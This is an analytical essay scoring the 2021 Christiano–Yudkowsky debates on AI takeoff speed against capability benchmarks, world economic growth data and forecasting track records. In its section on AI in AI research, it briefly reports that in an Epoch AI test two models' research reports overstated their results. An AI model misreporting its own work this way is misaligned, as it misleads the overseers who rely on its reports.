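On this scale, progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. On three measures (the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score), a single straight line did badly. The best fit was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

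The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

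If the pace rose two- to threefold when OpenAI released its o1 preview in September 2024, the best models were 1.3 to 2.6 years ahead of the old trend by the end of 2025, plus the size of the initial jump. By Cotra's standard this favors Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because the new trend was steady enough to extrapolate and the whole break was perhaps a quarter the size of AlphaZero's.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked at first like another break. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives its estimate in the title, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests six months of progress in two. Those estimates put the model four to six months ahead of trend. Todd also pointed out that the jump could be a fluke, or could reflect Anthropic catching up after being behind on Epoch AI's index.

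The case for acceleration became stronger in the autumn, when METR gained access to Anthropic's unreleased models. It found that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. When the internal models are included, the jump becomes part of a steeper trend.

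### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers had a similar dispute about individual skills. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which larger language models have but small ones lack, and which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Three-digit addition is a standard example. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the full model got 80% of these sums right, while the next largest version, less than a tenth of its size, got less than 10% right. Yudkowsky had said in September 2021 that a lot of things seemed to click for GPT-3 simultaneously.

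Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers grade the tests. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model has the same independent chance p of getting each digit right, its chance of getting a three-digit answer right is p³. A rise from 46% to 93% per digit then raises the score from 10% to 80%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the improvement with size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics that give little or no partial credit.

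That explains the shape of the curve, but it does less to account for the surprise, since accuracy per digit in the example still doubles from one model to the next. Partial credit is also the wrong measure for many purposes, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI later found that, even on graded metrics, some abilities stayed at chance level until a model's prediction error fell below a certain point.

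Predictions from small models worked for some skills and failed for others. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast how it would do on a set of short programming problems. It forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, a graded measure of the kind the Stanford group recommends. But OpenAI also described a reasoning test on which larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 got nearly everything right, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

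The choice of metric can hide a jump as well as create one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record at 50% reliability under METR's old task set, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. At 80% reliability, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. On METR's curve, its success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. Someone who needs reliable help with short tasks would hardly notice the improvement, though it would seem large to someone who wants occasional help with very long tasks. The choice matters less over several years, since METR finds very similar trends at both reliability levels.

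Progress can have a threshold even on a graded measure. In 2026 METR let models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. The scale could register tiny gains, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real improvement, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

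So the metric debate doesn't settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Having warning depends less on whether a continuous measure exists than on whether people were tracking it beforehand and knew which score would make a model useful or dangerous, which they did not for most of the abilities on Wei's list.

### Through the human range

Christiano suggested measuring how long AI takes to get from an "OK human" to a "pretty good human" to the "best human" at a task. He said AI had taken decades to go from strong amateur to champion in chess and Go. The table shows roughly when AI systems reached successive levels in mathematics and in programming contests.

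| Field | Level reached | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Above the human average on Poland's national school exam (Minerva) | June 2022 |
| Mathematics | Olympiad silver | July 2024 |
| Mathematics | Olympiad gold | July 2025 |
| Programming | About the median contestant (DeepMind's AlphaCode) | February 2022 |
| Programming | 85th percentile (AlphaCode 2) | December 2023 |
| Programming | 99.8th percentile (OpenAI's o3) | December 2024 |
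| Programming | All 12 problems at the university world finals, one more than the best human team (OpenAI) | September 2025 |

AI went from the level of an ordinary student to Olympiad gold in about three years, and from the level of a median contestant to better than the best team in a little over three and a half. Progress on the MATH benchmark was similar. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reports that a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medalist scored 90%. AI passed 40% in June 2022 and 90% in September 2024.

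Christiano was therefore right that the passage would take years, and Yudkowsky was right that it would be much quicker than in chess or Go. When Christiano offered to bet on such a passage, Yudkowsky foresaw that both of them would be right. A three-year passage on single tasks is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for the corresponding passage in general intelligence, as Cotra reminded Christiano.

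The times are more favorable to Yudkowsky if one follows a single line of models. On the contest site Codeforces, whose ratings work like Elo, OpenAI reported 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 808 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and about 2,720 for o3 in December 2024. GPT-4o was at the 11th percentile of human competitors, so OpenAI's models crossed most of the human range in seven months. Ratings rose about 356 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. At that rate, the gain of about 1,910 points from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken 5.4 years. The table compares this jump with the other trend breaks.

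| Measure | Period | Progress at the earlier rate | Time taken | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ratings, before deductions | 2012 to 2017 | 16 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| Codeforces ratings, OpenAI's models | May to December 2024 | 5.4 years | 0.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Epoch AI's index, excluding the initial jump | September 2024 to December 2025 | 2.6 to 3.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 to 2.6 years |
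| METR's 50% horizon | March 2023 to November 2025 | 3.5 to 4 years | 2.7 years | 0.8 to 1.3 years |

The Codeforces figure should be discounted more than AlphaZero's. Its earlier rate is based on two ratings that OpenAI may not have calculated in the same way, and o3 used far more computing power per problem. OpenAI was also partly catching up, since AlphaCode 2 had beaten 85% of contestants a year before. Even half the figure would be a substantial break from the trend in a field where several rich companies were competing, and Christiano expected breaks to be rare in such fields. But contest problems are short and easy to check, and the more varied measures in the table moved much less.

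Christiano also suggested a yardstick based on jobs rather than contests, which was the time between AI doing the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer and that of a $500,000-a-year one. Yudkowsky expected AI to replace highly paid programmers very soon after it was replacing most of the lower-paid ones. By the end of 2025, AI had not replaced most programmers at either level, so his forecast remains untested.

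In 2026 AI went beyond the Olympiad into research mathematics. In September, 14 months after the gold medals, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the example Yudkowsky had once given Ngo of something AI might do before the world ended. Zvi, in *AI #196* (2026), reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In a little over four years, AI went from the level of an average school student to solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations, and progress was fastest at the end.

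Christiano himself argued that the mathematical advances of October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and said that for many people this was an "extremely alarming warning shot", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Taken literally, ten years of progress in a month is a trend break of about ten years, as large as the one he had calculated for AlphaZero. But the break was in mathematical results. The models' ability had been rising visibly on tests since 2022, and results jumped once the models were good enough for research and companies could run them on thousands of problems at once. Yudkowsky meant something close to this when he said that steady improvement in a technology need not bring steady improvement in what it achieves. The verdict for 2022 to 2025 still holds, because AI took years to cross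 the human range in mathematics, but progress in those years gave little indication of how much would follow in the months after AI reached the top of that range.

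## Economic growth and faster AI research before transformative AI

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he predicted that this would happen. In a September 2021 debate with him, Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. They also disagreed about whether AI would gradually speed up AI research before it became dangerous.

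### The four-year doubling

For output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1). At the 2025 rate of 2.9%, doubling takes 24 years. The growth need not be even, since successive years of 8%, 14%, 22% and 34% would also double output.

Christiano applied the same rule to other doubling times, so he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The research group AI Impacts compared this pattern with estimates of past world output and found that since about 3000 BC, output had never doubled without first doubling at a quarter of the speed. Estimates for ancient times are very rough, but the industrial revolution fits the pattern.

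The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test if it had little effect on the economy until it was nearly transformative. A commenter replied with a simple model in which AI can replace any human work and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results if human output grows 3% a year and AI output starts at 1.4% of human output.

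| Year | AI output at year's end, as a share of human output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 34% | 24% |
| 4 | 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 291% | 102% |

Total output grows 2.2-fold in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, which meets Christiano's test. But the result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If it grew fourfold a year instead, total output would rise by only 67% in the four years before the one-year doubling, and if it grew tenfold, by only 26%. The commenter estimated that the test fails when AI output grows more than roughly threefold a year.

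The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourfold in 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's output, and such growth may slow long before AI rivals human work. Still, a world where AI grew steadily, with years of visible warning, could fail the test simply because the growth was steep. A commenter on *heretical thoughts on ai*, a discussion of an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, made the related point that doubts about AI's economic impact count against a slow takeoff only if that takeoff is supposed to have large economic effects.

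### Why Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend

One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for expecting ordinary growth until an abrupt end was statistical. In the log where Christiano and colleagues looked for bets, Yudkowsky described world output as the sum of a vast number of things, with bottlenecks at many stages of production, so an improvement at one stage does little for the total. An AI that built its own self-replicating machinery could break the trend because it wouldn't depend on the human economy. But he thought that having 95% of the technology for this might bring less than 10% of the impact.

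The other was regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He also argued that governments could raise output a great deal by opening borders and letting people build houses, but chose not to. He expected regulation to keep AI systems of middling intelligence from helping the economy much. There might be a few months or years with "strange half-genius systems running around", but they still wouldn't be allowed to build houses.

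He did not think this was inevitable. He found it plausible that a world with open borders and no limits on housing or medical supply would double its output before AGI, though perhaps not in four years. In such a world, he thought, people would already have built new cities for driverless cars that could handle 99% of road situations, and fenced out other traffic.

Christiano answered that houses and healthcare were the wrong examples, because nobody expected them to lead an explosion in growth. He was thinking of computing hardware, data centers and their suppliers, an industry already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra's examples of lightly regulated work included research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. Google, for instance, was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips.

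Yudkowsky thought the chip example would soon reach its limit. He saw more potential in better coding tools but guessed that even ten times as many programmers would not lift world output much. He conceded more on hardware. If AI could relieve every bottleneck in chipmaking, computing might quadruple from 2.5% of world output. That would raise world output by only about 10%, but he said it would start to feel like part of a foom.

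As Cotra and Christiano expected, regulators did not stop coding tools or data centers, but Yudkowsky's guess about programmers has also held so far. AI has greatly changed how people write software without visibly affecting world output. Regulation is only part of the reason, since software is one of the least regulated industries.

### The 10% milestone

A four-year doubling would come very late, so Christiano proposed an earlier sign, 10% growth in world output in a single year "before doom". He thought this very likely. In the table above, growth first passes 10% in the second year, two years before the one-year doubling begins.

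Yudkowsky thought 10% growth would be "genuinely hard" to reach. He imagined it happening if someone used GPT-4 to fake a mass movement on Twitter for looser housing rules before any political opposition had formed. Such growth was compatible with his model, but he said that if AI clearly caused it, that would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

He also sensibly wanted to exclude a rebound from a bad year. World output fell 3.0% in the pandemic year of 2020 and rose 6.5% in 2021. A somewhat deeper slump and a full recovery could have produced 10% growth with no contribution from AI.

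### World growth from 2022 to 2025

World output did not double in the scoring window. According to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), output at market exchange rates grew by 3.4% in 2022, 2.8% in 2023 and 2.9% in both 2024 and 2025. Over the four years, it grew by 12.6%, about a sixth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

The IMF's headline figures are somewhat higher because they adjust for price differences between countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer ones. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) gives an average of 3.5% for 2024 and 2025 on that basis, so both series are far below 10%.

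World growth did not speed up in 2026 either. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth, but war and debt* (2026) reports that in October the IMF forecast 3.1% growth for the year, with AI investment offsetting some of the damage from a war in the Middle East and high oil prices. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) describes growth as shifting from countries exposed to the energy shock toward those that benefit from demand for AI. AI can therefore have a considerable effect even when world growth is steady, though not an effect of several percentage points.

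### What AI added through investment and through use

AI can raise output when companies build data centers for it and when people use it to produce more than they would have otherwise. The construction counts as output as soon as companies pay for it, even if nobody finds a good use for the computers. Christiano's forecast covers both, since he expected the early growth to come largely from computing itself, but only the gains from use show whether AI is doing valuable work.

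Economists disagree widely about how much technology investment contributed to American growth in 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the first nine months to AI-related categories of investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year.

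Imports explain much of the gap. A country's output includes only what it produces, so if an American company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes to foreign suppliers, American output rises by $30. Furman counted all of the spending, and Hatzius subtracted the imports. The IMF is closer to Hatzius and expects the large share of imports in AI spending to offset AI's boost to the American economy. Furman also cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

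Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because a chip made in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese output. The five largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by roughly $200 billion in 2025, less than 0.2% of world output. Even with spending by smaller companies and on power supply, the total would be small compared with the world economy's 2.9% growth.

The gains from using AI were also small by the end of 2025, and harder to measure. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a large sample of Americans how much time generative AI saved them. They estimated that it saved 1.6% of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use it. If workers used that time productively, AI might have raised output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a 1.3% gain there would raise world output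 by about 0.3%.

Even that may be too high, since workers can save time without producing more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant change in either pay or hours through 2024.

The most optimistic evidence is a rise in American productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford put it at about 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thought AI was starting to show up in the statistics. One year of data can't settle whether he is right, because productivity growth varies a lot and has other causes. The IMF was more cautious in October 2026. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) reports that it found large gains on particular tasks but only a limited effect in economy-wide data.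 In the IMF's scenario where AI investment pays off well, world output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than otherwise. A doubling in four years would require output about 75% higher than ordinary growth would produce.

### Why four ordinary years settle little

Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth until transformative AI arrived, and growth has been ordinary so far. He gets almost no credit for this, because Christiano did not expect rapid growth so soon either. If Christiano would have given a 3% chance of a year with 10% growth by 2025, and Yudkowsky 0.5%, the absence of such a year would put Yudkowsky ahead by about 0.04 bits.

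The simple model shows why. In the two years before the table starts, total output grows by 3.3% and 3.9%, which few people would notice. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at the end of 2025 was about 0.025% of world output. If AI's output were that small and tripled every year, it would take nearly eight years to match human output, and growth would look normal for most of that time.

Events in 2026 were somewhat better for Yudkowsky. In September 2021 Christiano had named some things that would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world, including big mismatches between what AI looked technically able to do and what it achieved in practice, or AI that "looks really smart but it's just not adding much value". By November 2026 AI had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis while the IMF was forecasting slower growth than in 2025, which is a large mismatch. But the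 second description doesn't fit, because customers were paying AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Christiano also admitted that the criteria would be hard to make precise.

Christiano also described developments that would support his view but have not yet happened. He expected AI and robots to cut human work in manufacturing by perhaps half, with only a modest effect on total output. Yudkowsky agreed that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could duplicate itself, including its mining, chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be following Christiano's path. No company was close to building such a factory by the end of 2025.

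### A field that moves twice as fast

AI research could speed up long before the economy does, because it employs few people and doesn't require regulatory approval. Christiano expected AI to reach a stage where it made "(humans+AI) 2x as good at further AI progress", with later doublings coming faster. Later that autumn, Shulman argued that feedback from AI into AI hardware and software could produce wildly accelerating progress without any sudden leap in methods.

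Yudkowsky asked whether this stage would be reached if an old algorithm helped lay out a chip and researchers using the chip finished a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to achieve twice as much, even with practical bottlenecks. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, might then make the stage impossible to reach. Christiano accepted this and said that he would have been wrong in that case.

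Yudkowsky's forecast was less definite. He said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens "after the end of the world, hence doesn't happen", but he didn't want to commit to that until he understood the phrase. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before AI had automated large parts of AI research, because earlier versions might not have been useful for research or big companies might not have adopted them.

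Yudkowsky never ruled out a partial speed-up, so evidence of one counts only weakly against him. A few days after the first debate, Cotra asked him whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before the end, but he offered a prediction about something else.

Faster coding also speeds up research by less than one might expect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

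speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it three times faster, the team works 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. If AI made each task it helped with three times faster, it would have to help with three-quarters of the work to reach Christiano's stage, including choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

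### Programmers with and without AI

The best experiment from the scoring window found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 of them to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

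The programmers in this trial knew their code so well that an assistant could add little, and most of them used models that were soon out of date. The result therefore doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The more lasting lesson is that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. This is the gradual rise Christiano expected, inside a leading laboratory, but the figures are self-reported and could be much too high.

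METR repeated its experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance to work without AI makes such trials hard to run, and is a sign that the tools had become more useful.

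Two studies later in 2026 looked at the output of much larger groups. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not later undo a larger share of them. But developers may have split their work into smaller changes to meet the target, so useful output may have grown less than the number of changes.

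MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, and that downloads had not risen to match. This is the kind of bottleneck Yudkowsky had in mind, although it came from the ordinary work between writing code and releasing a product rather than from regulators. By Christiano's standard of overall output, the relevant increase is much closer to 30% than to 180%.

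### AI in AI research

None of those studies measured AI research directly. The clearest examples from the scoring window are small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign work to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power, and had sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The first result closely resembles Cotra's example from 2021, and its size supports Yudkowsky's view that such gains soon reach a limit.

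In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) had found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed them rejected both answers.

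These results also bear on Christiano's forecast to Yudkowsky that world output would double over four years before automated researchers could do "ML experiments from 2020 without human input". He allowed that such researchers might appear at the start of the doubling. By 2026 agents could write the code for such experiments, run them and report on them. If that is what Christiano meant, automated researchers already exist while the world economy is growing at 3%, and his forecast can be right only if the doubling is about to begin. If he meant researchers whose conclusions can be trusted, they did not yet exist. The first reading is closer to his words, so this counts modestly against him.

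The best evidence that AI is speeding up research is METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed, which sounds like the stage Christiano described. But the company also had far more money and computing power, and measuring overall progress doesn't separate their effect from AI's. One company's progress also doesn't show that the whole field has sped up.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, went further in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. AI's effect on research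 speed is the right quantity to estimate, but the estimate depends on judgments about how fast the laboratory would have moved without AI, which no experiment has tested.

Christiano was right that AI would start to help with research gradually in 2022 to 2025, and large companies adopted it as soon as it was useful. There is no good evidence that the field as a whole was moving twice as fast by the end of 2025, but the experience of 2026 makes that doubling look much nearer. Christiano's account would gain the most support if research sped up in visible steps over a year or more, such as to 1.5 times, then twice, then four times the old rate. Yudkowsky's would gain support if progress stayed limited by human judgment until one system suddenly needed no human help.

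### How much time the four-year test has left

Faster research makes Christiano's economic forecast harder to meet, because it leaves less time for the economy to respond. The table shows how fast the world economy would have to grow after 2027 for a four-year doubling to come first. The table uses the IMF's headline growth figures and its forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

| First one-year doubling | Preceding four years | Growth needed after 2027 |
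|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024 to 2027 | Too late: output would have risen only 14% |
| 2029 | 2025 to 2028 | 81% in 2028 |
| 2030 | 2026 to 2029 | 37% a year |
| 2031 | 2027 to 2030 | 25% a year |
| 2032 | 2028 to 2031 | 19% a year |

The AI Futures Project's forecasters see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, and explosive growth follows within a year or two, Christiano's test will almost certainly fail, even if AI's abilities rose smoothly. If the economic effects take until the 2030s, the test will still be undecided, and a year of 10% growth would be the first strong evidence for his side.

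Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that his forecast depended on timing. When Yudkowsky asked whether it would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055", Christiano said some of its important assumptions would then have failed and he "wouldn't put much stock in it at that point".

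## Retrospective assessments by others

Nobody appears to have published a systematic scorecard of the 2021 dialogues. The closest thing is a forum comment written after the July 2025 Olympiad results. Longer assessments of Yudkowsky's record exist, but they cover his earlier writing, and Christiano's record has received much less attention. A large 2022 forecasting tournament did not assess either man, but its results show how much weight a good near-term record deserves.

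### A partial rereading in 2025

The commenter had reread part of the first debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano and thought Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. But the commenter counted the Olympiad in Yudkowsky's favor and noted that Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, though that felt like an aside. The comparison was difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions. The commenter hoped others would use language models to help grade the old forecasts properly.

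The point about investment is the stronger of the two, because Yudkowsky had said what level of spending would move him toward Christiano's view. The point about coding is more doubtful, because OpenAI's models jumped well ahead of trend in programming contests during 2024 and coding assistants earned far more than Christiano's path implied. A reader who gave more weight to coding than to investment could reach the opposite conclusion from the same log.

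### What counts as a track record

In May 2022 Jotto, a pseudonymous member of the Metaculus community, published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. Jotto argues that to earn a reputation for forecasting, people must make their forecasts in advance, attach probabilities, and word them clearly enough that others agree on whether the event happened. They must also make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

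Jotto was responding partly to remarks Yudkowsky made to Christiano in 2021. Yudkowsky had said that events since his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson had favored his views over Hanson's, and that his early judgment of AGI's importance had held up better than what most effective altruists were saying at the time. Jotto called these remarks after-the-fact opinions rather than forecasts.

Yudkowsky had said he avoided numbers because he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found, and that nobody can know how good intuitions are without testing them. Jotto's argument justifies withholding credit from Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that his judgment is poor.

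In the comments, Yudkowsky claimed one successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". It was a question he had asked publicly on 18 April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer. He asked whether a prediction of what they would forecast in three years would be saner than their current forecast, meaning that they kept moving in a direction they should have foreseen. In May DeepMind announced Gato, a single program that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, and the forecasters moved their date closer by about another five years.

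Another commenter replied that most Metaculus users would have predicted the same thing, and personally gave an 80% chance of another five-year drop within three years. If Yudkowsky would have said 95%, he gained only a quarter of a bit on that commenter. Yudkowsky could answer that a forecast shouldn't drift in a direction its own users expect. That complaint is reasonable but not conclusive, because an average date can have an 80% chance of falling by five years and still be sound if it also has a 20% chance of rising by twenty.

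A forecaster who had worked on the question gave a more specific defense. The question required one system to handle both language tasks and a video game, and the forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build one until Gato appeared. Some of the shift in the forecast therefore reflected the question's wording rather than a change of mind about AI in general.

Jotto's standard also has a drawback, because some true and important beliefs are hard to turn into scorable questions. One commenter imagined someone in 1970 predicting that technology would progress more in computers than in rockets. That person would have been right, yet almost any precise test might have failed to capture the belief. Jotto suggested using a set of narrow questions that test the belief in different ways. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried this in 2021 and mostly failed to agree on the questions.

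Christiano did better than Yudkowsky by Jotto's standard of accountability, because he gave probabilities for Tesla, Waymo and the Olympiad's hardest problem as well as for gold. But these are too few to show whether he was well calibrated, that is, whether events he called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

### Yudkowsky's older predictions

A month after Jotto's post, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued more broadly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently written as though human extinction from AI were nearly certain, and Garfinkel thought many people were adopting this view out of respect for him.

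He offered six examples, none of them from the 2021 dialogues:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the 2008 debate he expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off a sudden takeoff.
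- By the early 2010s he treated his arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, although Garfinkel thought they had large gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on arguments from the mathematics of rational choice that other researchers later disputed.
- He had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and showed a tendency toward dramatic, overconfident claims. He called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. Only the first two examples are predictions that had clearly failed by 2022. The fourth and fifth count against Yudkowsky only if one accepts Garfinkel's criticism of the arguments.

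Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, raised the best objection, which was that counting errors this way favors people who make few bold claims. He argued that anyone working out new ideas in an unfamiliar field will make mistakes. He agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, but he would correct for that and still give the resulting view a lot of weight.

Garfinkel answered that the first person to take an idea seriously may be the best source of arguments for it without being the best judge of how likely it is to be true. Such a person may be attached to the idea, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. Garfinkel conceded that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that he had not properly defended his overall conclusion about deference. He had picked the cases that came to mind after reading old white papers and mailing lists,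 and he already believed that Yudkowsky's reputation was too high.

Ngo and Rohin Shah, another participant in the dialogues, then argued about whether calibration matters much in practice. Ngo supposed that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and that everyone else gives them 10%. If one halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives him 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is about 20%, only twice what it would be without him. Shah replied that the differences can be enormous. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent engineered pandemics from causing extinction matters in only one world in 10,000, whereas Shah thought it mattered in more than half. It is therefore useful to know whether a forecaster's extreme numbers are credible, even if his ideas are good.

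The most systematic scorecard concerns the debate that Yudkowsky had cited in his own favor. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn went through some 700 pages of argument from 2008 to 2013, looking for predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. Working from a single set of documents limits cherry-picking. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Some of the results were:

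| Question | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
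| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though other weightings could make the two about equal or put Hanson well ahead. The third call drew the most objections. Developers can attach an image model to a language model and can sometimes average the internal numbers of two closely related networks. But commenters pointed out that companies still trained each new language model largely from scratch, and that separately trained models can't simply exchange knowledge. Reversing that call would put Yudkowsky ahead three to two on these five questions.

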